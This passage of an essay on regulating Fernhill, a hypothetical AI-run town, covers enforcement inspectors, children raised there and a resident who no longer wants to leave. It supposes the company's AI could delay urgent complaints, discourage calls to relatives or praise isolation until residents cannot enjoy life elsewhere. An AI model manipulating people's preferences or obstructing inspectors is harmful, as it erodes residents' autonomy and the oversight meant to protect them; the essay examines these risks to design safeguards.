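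Every other provision depends on the inspectors who enforce it. If they used Fernhill's AI to sort complaints, it could delay the important ones. They need their own phone line, their own copies of the accounts and preferably a few people who pose as residents and ask to leave, much as researchers tested companion apps with simulated goodbyes. They also need a way to punish the company without harming the residents. Closing Fernhill overnight would do to 300 people what the July closures did to Yan, so the inspectors should replace the managers first and close Fernhill only if residents get notice and housing.

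Fernhill admits only adults, but children will be born there who have not agreed to anything, and their case is the hardest. Alexander's visiting teacher would help, but a child who has lived with the AI since birth would need more than a lesson about other places. She could attend school in the town and make friends there. Ben-Porath would rather help adults who leave than have schools teach children to question their upbringing, because she wants to protect minority cultures. That reason is weak here because the residents are a company's customers and their culture is only five years old.

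### A resident who no longer wants to leave

Suppose the company follows every rule, and after five years the lonely man spends his six weeks in a flat near his brother. They have dinner twice. He goes to a choir rehearsal and finds it badly organized. On the third day he asks when he can go back, and in the sixth week he still wants to. He has his money, his records and a place to live, but he doesn't want any of them.

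He may be happy at Fernhill. He has real friends there, and missing them is a good reason to return. But his six weeks away would have gone the same way if an AI had spent five years making him unable to enjoy anything else. Nearly half of De Brigard's students chose to keep the life they were used to when they knew nothing about the alternative, and six weeks may not be long enough to make the outside world familiar again. A longer absence would be a fairer test, but it would also keep him from his friends because of a doubt he doesn't share.

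Other residents' choices give some evidence. If 90 of the 300 decide not to return after their time away, people can evidently come to dislike Fernhill, and his wish to stay means more. If only two leave, the inspectors should look closely at the AI, though a very good town would also lose few residents. They could check whether it had discouraged calls to relatives or praised residents for staying in. Rules about what the AI may do during the five years would protect him better than any check at the gate, because they would apply before his preferences changed.

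If the inspectors find nothing wrong, nobody has good grounds to keep him out of Fernhill. His adviser can show him the note from his first week with the companion, in which he worried about losing touch with his brother, and he can reply that he worries less now. The rules, including the fund and the yearly visits, should then start again with his new term. Allcard left about five years after the last of her largest gifts, though one of the judges remarked that when she gave away her fortune, it had never occurred to her that she might want to leave.
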